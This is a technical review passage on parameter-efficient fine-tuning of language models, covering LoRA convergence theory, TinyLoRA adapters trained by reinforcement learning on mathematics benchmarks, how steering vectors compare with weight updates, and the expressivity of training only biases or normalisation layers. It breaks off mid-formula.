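Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, treat more general losses. They study the points where gradient descent can settle, at which the gradient is zero and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

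- Full fine-tuning, with a penalty that corresponds to LoRA's weight decay, has a best solution $X_*$ of some low rank $r_*$.
- The LoRA rank $r$ is at least $r_*$.
- Within some distance of $X_*$, the loss slopes towards it at a rate of at least $\mu$, and its curvature in the relevant low-rank directions is at most $\beta$.

If $2\mu > \beta$, every settling point $X = BA$ within that distance is a global minimum. Real losses rarely curve so evenly. In the more realistic case, where $2\mu \le \beta$, a settling point is either a global minimum or satisfies

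$$\sigma_r(X) \;\ge\; \frac{2\mu}{\beta}\,\sigma_{r_*}(X).$$

A bad solution therefore has to make substantial use of all $r$ of its directions. For example, when $\mu = 1$, $\beta = 10$, $r_* = 4$ and $r = 8$, the trained update is a global minimum if its fourth singular value is 1 and its eighth is below 0.2. Kim and colleagues also show that a bad solution must lie far from $X_*$. They call this failing loudly, because a developer could notice the high rank, large weights and poor results on new data.

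LoRA's usual settings make such a failure less likely. $B$ starts at zero, so the update also starts at zero, close to where Kim and colleagues expect the good solutions. Weight decay, which pulls all trained numbers towards zero, has the same effect as penalising the sum of the singular values of $BA$, which tends to reduce the smaller ones to zero. This does not prove that training never reaches a bad solution.

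The assumption that the best solution is low-rank depends heavily on that penalty. Kim and colleagues measured the highest rank among the updates from full fine-tuning on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The rank was 749 without a penalty, 107 with a penalty of 0.001, 5 with 0.005, and 1 with 0.1. The curvature assumption is also strong, because it excludes losses such as the one Nguyen-Chi and colleagues constructed, where LoRA gets stuck at zero.

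The theorem does not explain the collapse that Kazakov and Javat found. They used no weight decay, so there is little reason to expect the best solution in their setup to be low-rank. Kim and colleagues also analyse a fixed dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, which change as it learns. The failed rank-128 adapter does not look like one of the theorem's bad solutions either, since its effective rank of 9.7 suggests that most of its directions carried little of the update. Most importantly, the theorem describes where training can converge, and a run whose steps are too large may never converge.

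## Adapters with fewer than a thousand trained numbers

Rank-1 LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning in several reinforcement learning experiments, but it still trains 2.62 million numbers in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For each matrix it adapts, it trains one column and one row, with a number for every output and every input, so LoRA can train fewer numbers only by leaving some matrices out. A smaller adapter has to fix its directions in advance and train only how much of each to add.

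### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

LoRA-XS takes its directions from the frozen matrix itself. It finds the $r$ largest components of $W$ by SVD, with their output directions in $U$, their input directions in $V$ and their sizes in the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$. All three stay frozen, and training changes only a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ between them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top.$$

At rank 1, $R$ is a single number that makes the largest component of $W$ stronger or weaker. At rank 2, $R$ has four numbers. Two rescale the two largest components, and the other two connect the input direction of one component to the output direction of the other. LoRA-XS trains $r^2$ numbers per matrix, whatever the matrix's size. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 matrices in its layers, so rank-1 LoRA-XS trains 224 numbers.

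TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues introduced, replaces $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trains only the $u$ weights $v_i$:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i.$$

For example, suppose the two largest components of $W$ have sizes 10 and 5, and there is one random matrix, with rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.1). Setting its weight to 0.1 changes $W$ along these directions as follows:

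$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}10.5 & -1\\ 1 & 5.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

A different weight would move all four entries in the same proportions.

With one number per matrix, TinyLoRA is no smaller than rank-1 LoRA-XS. The remaining savings come from sharing each number among several matrices. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of seven matrices, the counts are:

- 196 numbers if every matrix has its own.
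- 49 if every four neighbouring matrices share one.
- 13 if every 16 share one, because 196/16 is 12.25 and the last group is incomplete.
- 1 if all of them share it.

Thirteen numbers stored at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes. TinyLoRA's weight update is proportional to the trained numbers, so the method is a version of the random-subspace training that Li and colleagues used in 2018. TinyLoRA confines the random directions to the strongest components of each matrix.

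Two related methods train vectors instead of matrices. VeRA freezes a pair of random matrices and trains vectors that rescale their rows, so the number of trained values still grows with the width of the model. Uni-LoRA trains one vector and uses a fixed random projection to turn it into all the entries of an ordinary LoRA adapter.

In trials on 3-billion-weight models, Morris and colleagues found that, for a given total of trained numbers, giving each matrix one number of its own worked better than sharing several numbers widely. A frozen rank of 2 did slightly better than 1, and higher ranks did worse, which they suspect is because higher ranks make optimisation harder. Raising the frozen rank changes which updates the adapter can reach, but the set of reachable updates still has only as many dimensions as there are trained numbers, so the adapter is no more expressive in the usual sense.

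### GSM8K with 13 numbers

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 word problems of GSM8K, with either SFT or GRPO. In the GRPO runs, they made three passes through the problems and sampled four answers to each. For every adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and averaged over three random seeds, so a poorly tuned learning rate probably doesn't explain the results.

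| Trained numbers | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single number with GRPO raised accuracy by about 4 points. The 120-number adapter recovered 95% of the gain from full fine-tuning, which implies that full fine-tuning reached about 96% accuracy. By that estimate, training 13 numbers recovered about three quarters of the gain. SFT did best with a million or more trained numbers.

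### Why reinforcement learning might need fewer numbers

Morris and colleagues give two reasons why reinforcement learning could work with less capacity than SFT: rewards carry far fewer bits than demonstrations, and they separate useful information from noise. Suppose a model sometimes checks its arithmetic and sometimes begins with "Sure". Checking makes a correct answer more likely, so over many samples the updates in its favour add up. The greeting doesn't affect correctness, so the updates for and against it cancel. A demonstration doesn't mark which parts matter, so SFT trains the model to reproduce the greeting as well as the arithmetic.

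The bit count alone cannot explain the 13-number result. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each hold at most 208 bits. The GRPO run used 90,000 sampled answers, so at one bit per answer its rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. Even a tenth of that would be 43 times what the adapter can hold. The argument that a rank-1 adapter can store all the information in the rewards therefore doesn't extend to adapters this small. A 13-number adapter must discard nearly all of that information, and it can work only if what remains is enough to find good values for the 13 numbers.

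The separation argument fits better with other evidence. Tan and colleagues found that SFT stored about three times as much example-specific information as GRPO at equal accuracy, as one would expect if SFT uses capacity on details that the task does not need. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 numbers on mathematics, once with direct reinforcement learning and once with on-policy distillation from a teacher that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Distillation gave only about 10% higher reward for the same number of steps, although its token-by-token signal is far denser.

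A dense signal therefore does not by itself require a large adapter. In distillation, the model learns from its own answers, and its teacher differs from the base model mainly in what the teacher learned through reinforcement learning. In SFT on GSM8K, the model has to imitate solutions written by someone else. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on a model's own outputs. The missing experiment is SFT on the model's own correct answers, with the same 13 trained numbers.

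### Recovered gain on harder problems

For a harder test, Morris and colleagues trained models on 8,523 difficult problems, following the recipe in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The recovered gains below are based on each model's average score across these benchmarks.

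| Model, as Morris and colleagues label it | Trained numbers | Average score | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (32.7 before training, 48.0 after full fine-tuning) | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | 129,024 | 46.9 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (40.3 before, 55.2 after) | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| | 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (37.2 before, 59.5 after) | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
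| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |

The recovered gain varies widely between the benchmarks in the average. With 13 numbers, the 7B model labelled Instruct recovered all of the small gain on GSM8K and 74% of the gain on MATH-500, but only 11% on Minerva Math, which contains university-level science problems. The 196-number result is more reliable than the 13-number result because it depends less on AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems but make up a third of the average. Without them, the 13-number adapter's recovered gain falls from 66% to 53%, while the 196-number adapter's rises slightly, to 90%.

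Small adapters did much worse on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra mathematical pretraining. It has the same number of matrices as the ordinary 7B model, but training 196 numbers recovered only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning and slightly lowered the MATH-500 score. Training 100,352 numbers recovered only four fifths of the gain. Full fine-tuning improved this model by 22 points, compared with 15 for the ordinary one, so there may have been more to learn.

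### Which model the baseline describes

The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may mix two models. Morris and colleagues state that they took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores, 40.3 and 55.2, from Zeng and colleagues, who report them for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B. If Morris and colleagues also trained their adapters on the base model, the label is wrong but the recovered gains are still correct. If they trained them on the Instruct model, as they say, the starting score in the formula is wrong.

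The choice of starting model could make a large difference. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the Instruct model scores 75.5 on MATH without any further training. The 13-number adapter scored 74.6 on MATH-500, a subset of the same benchmark. If that adapter started from the Instruct model, it may have added nothing on these problems, although differences in prompts and scoring could also explain the similar scores. Both papers label Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same way, so the lower recovered gains on that model deserve more weight.

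Zeng and colleagues always took the most probable token from the untrained models but sampled randomly from the trained ones. Part of the measured difference in scores may therefore come from decoding instead of training.

### How much of the gain is answer format

On GSM8K, the untrained 7B model scores 76% in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second. Measured from 88.2%, the 13-number adapter's 91% is an improvement of about 3 points instead of 15. So up to 12 of the 15 points could come from learning the answer format that the first experiment's checker accepts. This is only an upper estimate, because the 88.2% may come from a different model, and Morris and colleagues don't report how many of the untrained model's errors were formatting errors. Rescoring the untrained model's answers with a more lenient checker would show how many were.

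Format is a less convincing explanation for the harder benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues observe that the Qwen2.5-7B base model already follows the required answer format at the start of training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that training changes only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. In their runs, larger adapters tended to produce longer answers and earn higher rewards. Longer reasoning is more than formatting because the extra steps can help the model reach the correct answer, but training a few numbers may be enough to produce longer reasoning.

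### Larger models and other families

Among the Qwen2.5 Instruct models, the larger ones needed fewer trained numbers, in absolute terms, to get within 5% of full fine-tuning on GSM8K, and very small adapters improved only the larger models. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found the same tendency in much smaller models in 2020. Morris and colleagues infer that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks. Their largest models had about 8 billion weights, so this is a long extrapolation. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show that two models of the same size can need very different adapters.

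The model family matters at least as much. Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% with 13 numbers, while the Llama model needed about 500 to reach 85% and barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained numbers, the 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 74% and the Llama model of that size scored 60%.

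Morris and colleagues suggest differences in architecture or pretraining as the cause, and say Qwen's pretraining data may have contained similar problems. A related explanation is that reinforcement learning may have less to change in Qwen, so a smaller adapter could be enough. Zeng and colleagues report measurements that support this. They used another language model to count how often answers included behaviours such as checking a result or trying several cases. During full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, these behaviours became about three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B they were common from the start and hardly changed.

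### Good settings that GRPO misses

With so few numbers to train, researchers can search for good values without computing gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (*How Low Can You Go*, 2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 1 to 256 numbers shared by all matrices. They confirm that TinyLoRA keeps most of the reasoning gain on Qwen2.5 models under GRPO, though their comparison at large sizes is with LoRA, not full fine-tuning.

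They then replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which tries one setting of the adapter, measures the share of training problems the model solves, and chooses the next setting using a statistical model fitted to all results so far. They searched only settings that GRPO could have reached with its learning rate and number of steps.

On Qwen2.5-7B with two trained numbers, Bayesian optimisation beat GRPO by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on MATH-500 when answers were sampled randomly. GRPO therefore missed better settings within its range even in two dimensions, which means its scores can understate what a tiny adapter can express. When the models always picked the most probable token, Bayesian optimisation scored 1.0 point lower than GRPO on GSM8K and 1.1 points higher on MATH-500, so part of its advantage under random sampling may come from settings that make the model's answers less random.

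The two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other on both benchmarks when answers were sampled, and within 1.6 points when the models always picked the most probable token. This held for the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, with one, two or four trained numbers. A weak optimiser is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Llama responds less to tiny adapters.

### Code, databases and robots

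Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, while Zhu and colleagues also tested programming, general knowledge and database queries, on the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B. In the database task, the model could run up to five rounds of queries before answering. For each domain, Zhu and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA teacher with reinforcement learning and distilled it into a TinyLoRA adapter with 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices. Each adapter has 3,984 numbers in total, more than Morris and colleagues' smallest but far fewer than rank-1 LoRA.

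The small adapters kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, but the share of the teachers' gain they recovered would be lower. This result also doesn't show that direct training finds equally good adapters. When Zhu and colleagues trained TinyLoRA directly with reinforcement learning, the accuracy they could guarantee on new problems was 15% lower on average.

Some of the gains here may also come from learning the answer format. The database task required the answer inside special tags, and the general-knowledge task gave credit only for answers in a "boxed" marker. An adapter trained on mathematics, where answers are also boxed, transferred especially well to general knowledge. It may have taught the model to reason better, to box its answers, or both.

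The clearest evidence of side effects comes from robotics. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) trained adapters of 8 to 384 numbers for a 7-billion-weight model that controls a simulated robot arm. They wanted the arm to carry objects higher while still completing its task. They used GRPO and an evolutionary search, which tries random variations of the adapter and keeps the better ones.

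An adapter with 256 numbers, trained by evolutionary search, made the arm carry objects 120 to 135 mm higher on the two training tasks and succeed in 92% of attempts. But average success on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 24%. The strongest GRPO adapter, which had 384 numbers, reduced that average to 37%. An adapter with very few numbers can still harm performance on a broad range of tasks because each number can change many matrices at once.

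Scaling an update down after training undid much of this damage. At full strength, the 256-number GRPO adapter raised objects by 65 mm but left success on the other tasks at 54%. At 60% strength, it raised them by 32 mm and success on the other tasks was 93%. Larger adapters, up to 256 numbers, also had more effect for the same damage. When GRPO updates were scaled to keep success on the other tasks at 90%, the adapter with 8 numbers raised objects by about 3 mm, the one with 64 by about 13 mm and the one with 256 by about 36 mm. The adapter with 384 did slightly worse than the one with 256.

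Tcheng and Zhu ran each configuration with only one random seed. They also did not compare the adapters with full fine-tuning, so their results cannot show how much of its gain the adapters recovered. The results do show that score and size are not enough to judge a tiny adapter. Morris and colleagues did not test whether their adapters damaged abilities outside mathematics.

### What the count leaves out

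The 13 trained numbers specify the update only for someone who already has the base model and the code. TinyLoRA also uses the frozen directions in $U$ and $V$. At rank 2, these contain about 5.2 million numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, twice as many as a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Anyone with the base model can recompute these directions and regenerate the random matrices from a seed, so neither has to be stored with the adapter. But the directions come from pretraining, and their usefulness is one reason so few new numbers are enough.

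Zhu and colleagues account for these ingredients explicitly because they want to prove that an adapter will work on new problems. If an adapter has a description of $C$ bits, it is one of at most $2^C$ possibilities, which limits how likely it is to do well on $m$ training problems by luck. The main part of the resulting penalty on accuracy is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}.$$

Rounding each adapter's numbers to five possible values reduced the mathematics adapter to 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 training problems, the penalty in the guarantee is about 7.7 percentage points. For an adapter of a million bits it would be 87 points, which would make the guarantee almost worthless. The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

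Zhu and colleagues had to fix the frozen directions, random seed, rank and adapter placement before training for the bit count to be valid. They chose the number of rounding levels from ten options after training, and added 4 bits for that choice. Morris and colleagues chose their frozen rank and sharing scheme after trials on smaller models, which adds little to the count because choosing among 16 combinations takes only 4 bits.

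Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit trained numbers worked better than 16-bit ones, even when equal storage meant using half as many. Thirteen 32-bit numbers take 52 bytes, instead of 26 at 16 bits.

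## What adding a vector to the activations can and cannot express

TinyLoRA trains very few numbers but still changes weight matrices, whereas a steering vector leaves them unchanged. Ostermann and colleagues treat both steering and fine-tuning as forms of adaptation, but compare them on practical properties such as resource use and reversibility. Whether the added vector can vary with the input mainly determines how much of a weight update's effect it can reproduce.

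### From a constant vector to a linear map

Let $h$ be the residual stream after some layer, with $d$ numbers per token. The interventions below are in order of expressivity, with sizes for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where $d = 4{,}096$.

| Intervention | New value of $h$ | Trained numbers | Equivalent weight or bias change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | $h + s$ | 4,096 | A bias on the output of the layer's last MLP matrix |
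| Vector scaled by the input | $h + b\,(a\cdot h)$ | 8,192 | Rank-1 LoRA on an identity matrix inserted into the stream |
| ReFT at rank 4 | $h + U(V^\top h + c - U^\top h)$ | 32,772 | Rank-4 LoRA on the inserted matrix, plus a bias |
| Full linear map | $h + Mh + s$ | 16.8 million | Any change to the inserted matrix, plus a bias |

The scaled vector cannot exactly reproduce the constant vector, because $a \cdot h$ normally varies between tokens. Adding a trained constant $c$, as in $b\,(a\cdot h + c)$, fixes this.

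In *ReFT* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues proposed representation fine-tuning, a family of trained interventions on hidden states. The table shows its main version, LoReFT, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compares with plain steering vectors. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $U^\top h$ gives the coordinates of the hidden state $h$ along them. LoReFT replaces those coordinates with $V^\top h + c$. For example, if $h = (3, 5)$, $U = (1, 0)$, $V = (0, 1)$ and $c = 2$, LoReFT replaces the first coordinate, 3, with 5 + 2, which gives (7, 5). If $V = U$, the terms in the update that depend on $h$ cancel, and LoReFT adds only the constant vector $Uc$ to the state.

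When an intervention affects the input of only one matrix $W$, an ordinary weight or bias change can reproduce it exactly:

$$W(h+s) = Wh + Ws, \qquad W(h+Mh) = (W+WM)\,h.$$

The constant vector becomes a bias, and the linear map becomes a weight update whose rank is at most that of $M$. The residual stream is different because every later layer reads it and the skip connection carries it forward unchanged. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that the original model has no matrix there that could absorb the change. They show that LoReFT is a LoRA update to an inserted identity matrix, with its constant part confined to the same $r$ directions. LoReFT also acts only at selected prompt positions, which a fixed matrix cannot do because it treats every position alike.

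### Small changes to activations and to weights

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare steering with fine-tuning inside the gated MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

$$\text{GLU}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(a_g)\odot a_u, \qquad a_g = W_g h,\quad a_u = W_u h.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The nonlinearity $\phi$ turns $a_g$ into gates that control how much of each entry of $a_u$ passes through, and $W_d$ writes the result back to the stream. If steering changes the MLP's input by a small $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

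$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot(W_g\,\Delta h)+\phi(a_g)\odot(W_u\,\Delta h)\big].$$

If fine-tuning instead makes small changes to the three matrices, the output changes by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m+W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot(\Delta W_g\,h)+\phi(a_g)\odot(\Delta W_u\,h)\big].$$

The expressions have the same form except for the term $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, which changes how the MLP writes its features to the stream. Steering the MLP's input can change the output only through the existing $W_d$. If $W_d$ is zero, for example, no change to the input changes the output, but fine-tuning can still make $W_d$ nonzero. An intervention after the MLP can supply the missing term because it adds to the output directly.

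The match is weaker than Adila and colleagues suggest when they describe the missing term as the only difference. For the bracketed parts to agree term by term, a single $\Delta h$ must satisfy both $W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 28,672 equations with 4,096 unknowns. They have a solution for special updates, such as $\Delta W_g = W_gM$ and $\Delta W_u = W_uM$, but not for most. A $\Delta h$ chosen separately for every input could often still produce the right output, including the missing term, but it would be a complicated function of $h$ that a constant or linear adapter generally cannot match.

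### Steering after the whole block

Adila and colleagues recommend intervening at the end of each transformer block, once the stream includes both the attention and MLP outputs. An adapter placed directly on the MLP's output takes only that output as its input, while an adapter after the block also has access to what attention and earlier layers have added to the stream. If $W_d$ is zero, the MLP's output is zero for every input, so an adapter on that output can only add a constant, but an adapter after the block can still add a vector that depends on the input.

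Adding a constant vector $s$ to the MLP's output gives the same result as adding it to the block's output, so steering after the block has an advantage only for adapters that depend on the input.

Adila and colleagues also found that the MLP's output in a Llama model was 40 to 70% of the size of the whole block's output. They take this as a sign that steering after the MLP misses part of what fine-tuning changes. The evidence is indirect, because the size of an output does not limit the size of a correction added to it.

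A linear adapter after the block cannot always replace one on the MLP's output. It can do so exactly if the MLP's output and the rest of the stream occupy separate subspaces, because a projection then isolates the MLP's part. In real models the two usually overlap. Adila and colleagues prove that the best achievable relative error is

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i,$$

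where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the correction to be copied, collected over a set of inputs. The angles $\theta_i$ measure how far this correction lies from anything that a linear map of the block's output can produce. The error is small when the MLP roughly preserves which inputs are similar to one another.

### Functions that only steering or only fine-tuning reaches

Consider a block that computes $x + W_2F(x)$, where $F$ is a fixed set of nonlinear features. Adila and colleagues compare changing $W_2$, as fine-tuning would, with steering the block's output through a linear adapter. Fine-tuning can reweight $F(x)$ but cannot change the $x$ from the skip connection. Steering applies the same linear map to the whole sum, so it cannot adjust the two terms separately. Together, the two methods can produce almost any mixture of $x$ and $F(x)$.

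Their example is a two-dimensional output in which $x$ and $F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$ both lie on the horizontal axis. The base model gives $(x + F(x),\,0)$. The two methods can reach

$$\text{fine-tuning: } (x+\alpha_1F(x),\ \alpha_2F(x)), \qquad \text{steering: } (\beta_1(x+F(x)),\ \beta_2(x+F(x))).$$

The horizontal coordinate at two inputs is enough to show that neither method covers the other:

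| Horizontal coordinate | At $x = 1$ | At $x = -1$ | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | −1 | |
| Fine-tuning $W_2$ | $1+\alpha_1$ | −1 | the second value is always −1 |
| Linear steering | $2\beta_1$ | $-\beta_1$ | the first value is always −2 times the second |

Steering can produce 4 and −2, which fine-tuning cannot. Fine-tuning can produce 1 and −1, which steering cannot.

The example keeps the features frozen, so it does not show that steering is more expressive than full fine-tuning in any respect. If the MLP also had the feature $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, it could build $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and fine-tuning could then rescale $x$ as well. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the result requires an $F$ that cannot represent the identity. A wide MLP with all its weights trainable may come close to representing it.

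Adila and colleagues trained the two adapters together to test whether the methods complement each other, and the results were mixed. Without constraints, the adapters tended to learn the same directions, so the team forced their outputs to be orthogonal. The combination then beat a LoRA of similar size on GSM8K by 0.6 and 0.5 points for two models. But on a third model it scored 5 points lower than LoRA on Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two nouns a blank in a sentence refers to.

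### How close trained interventions come to full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues report that their adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04% of the parameters. These are not constant vectors. Each adapter is a low-rank function of the hidden state,

$$h \to h + W_2\,\phi(W_1h),$$

at rank 8 after every block, and $\phi$ is the identity in the main comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes about 2.1 million numbers, only slightly fewer than rank-1 LoRA on every matrix.

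They also trained a version with one constant vector per layer. The table gives the average difference from supervised full fine-tuning over six tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Constant vector | Rank-1 adapter | Rank-8 adapter | ReFT, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −6.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −10.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −4.7 | +0.8 |

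Letting the vector depend on the input helped overall, though on the Llama model a rank-1 adapter did no better than a constant vector. This is consistent with the ordering by expressivity, because a rank-1 adapter without a bias cannot represent every constant vector.

ReFT's poor results probably come from training or from where it acted, not from limited expressivity. In LoReFT's formula, $V - U$ can be any matrix of the right shape, so at the same rank and positions LoReFT can represent every linear adapter that Adila and colleagues trained, and can add a bias. Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer, but do not make clear whether they also applied it at every token. They acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the effect of the site from the effect of intervening at every layer.

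An adapter can also score close to full fine-tuning without having learned anything. On Winogrande, which has two possible answers, the fully fine-tuned Gemma model scored 51.4%, so guessing would have come within two points of it. Adila and colleagues give no scores for the untrained models on these tasks, so their results do not show how much of full fine-tuning's gain the adapters recovered.

In a reinforcement learning test on GSM8K, their adapters raised a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model's score from 10.2% to about 84%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA. The test did not include full fine-tuning, and the low starting score for a model already trained to reason suggests that part of the gain came from learning the answer format. Sinii and colleagues' vectors, also trained by reinforcement learning, are a stricter test because they are constant.

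### Turning a trained adapter into a constant vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a trained LoRA adapter and derive a steering vector from it. They multiply the adapter by a strength $s$ and measure how the hidden state starts to move as $s$ rises from zero:

$$h'(x,s)\approx h(x)+s\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}(x,0).$$

The derivative is a direction in activation space that varies with the input $x$. Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts, which gives the constant vector with the smallest mean squared error.

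This procedure introduces two errors. The first arises because the hidden state does not move in a straight line as the adapter's strength $s$ increases. Kunda and colleagues bound this error by $s^2/2$ times a measure of the path's curvature, so doubling the strength can quadruple the bound. The second comes from averaging over inputs. If an adapter moves the state by +1 on half the prompts and by −1 on the other half, the average is zero, and the vector does nothing even though the adapter has a strong effect. They bound this error by how fast the direction changes with the input and how far apart the inputs are.

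The experiments tested the vectors on three writing styles, separately and in combination, using three models of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. A classifier measured how often the answers showed each requested style.

| Style | Constant vector at one layer | Weight adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate analogies | 19.8% | 74.8% |
| Bullet points | 65.9% | 94.4% |
| Archaic language | 53.6% | 70.6% |
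| Average | 46.4% | 79.9% |

The vectors outperformed those from other steering methods, the best of which averaged 30.3%, but they lost much of the adapters' effect, especially for analogies. An analogy has to suit the question, so averaging, which removes dependence on the input, may harm analogies more than bullet points. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because the vectors acted at one layer and the weight adapters at all of them. The figures also come from a merging method that Kunda and colleagues designed to reduce curvature. When the adapters were simply added together, the vectors averaged 42.6% and the adapters 78.2%.

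### Large changes and changes that depend on the token

All of these first-order comparisons become inaccurate when changes are large. For example, an MLP unit with a ReLU gate and all weights equal to 1 outputs $h^2$ for a positive input $h$. If steering raises $h$ from 1 to 1.1, the linear approximation predicts an increase of 0.2, and the true increase is 0.21. If steering raises $h$ from 1 to 2, the approximation predicts an increase of 2, and the true increase is 3.

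A constant vector also has the same strength at every token, whether a digit in a sum or a comma, whereas the strength of a rank-1 LoRA update depends on the input.

Later layers can turn this uniform change into different effects:

- Normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. A vector of length 1 turns a stream of length 2 much more than one of length 100.
- Gates respond to thresholds. Adding 0.5 to a ReLU unit's input switches the unit on if the input was −0.2 and has no effect if it was −1.
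- Attention can start to favour certain tokens.

To see how attention changes, let $H$ be the matrix that combines a head's query and key weights, so that token $i$ gives token $j$ the score $h_i^\top Hh_j$. Leaving out normalisation and position encoding, a vector $s$ added to the stream before the head changes the score to

$$h_i^\top Hh_j+s^\top Hh_j+h_i^\top Hs+s^\top Hs.$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $s^\top Hh_j$ can make the head favour tokens with some feature, such as digits, but it does so equally for every token $i$. The vector therefore cannot directly give the head a new rule for pairing particular queries with particular keys. A weight update can, by changing $H$. Later layers can still combine these effects into more complicated ones, so this limit does not apply to the whole model.

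### Training only biases

A steering vector acts like a bias in the residual stream, and biases inside a network can be very expressive. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with one hidden layer, $y = A\,\phi(Bx+b)$, where $A$ and $B$ are frozen at random values and only $b$ is trained. With ReLU and enough hidden units, some choice of $b$ approximates any given continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

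The proof selects a small network inside the large random one. An ordinary trained network of some finite size can approximate the target function. If the random network is wide enough, it almost certainly contains units whose weights are close to those of each unit in the trained network. Those units get matching biases, and all the others get biases so negative that ReLU outputs zero for every allowed input.

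A network may need to be enormously wide to contain such units by chance. If a unit has 10 weights, and each must fall within a window that covers a tenth of the random range, on average only one random unit in 10 billion qualifies. Williams and colleagues describe the widths in their proof as "exceedingly massive" and treat the theorem as a statement about existence, not scaling.

In practice, bias training worked at much smaller widths. A network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks using the same random weights and a separate set of biases for each task. On most of them, it came close to a fully trained network of the same size, with 32,000 trained numbers instead of about 25 million. In a separate experiment, bias-trained recurrent networks failed to learn an oscillation when their frozen random weights were too small, although fully trained networks with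 the same number of trained parameters succeeded.

### Training only the normalisation layers

A normalisation layer can multiply each unit by a trained scale and add a trained shift. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) studies ReLU networks in which only these scales and shifts are trained and the weight matrices are frozen at random values. It proves that if the inputs are bounded and the target network has width $d$, a random network with twice the target's depth and width $d^2$ in every other layer can match the target exactly with probability 1.

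Two random layers replace each target matrix. If suitable shifts keep the ReLU units between them switched on, the two layers compute the linear map

$$W_2\,\Gamma\,W_1=\sum_{i=1}^{d^2}\gamma_i\,(\text{column } i \text{ of } W_2)(\text{row } i \text{ of } W_1),$$

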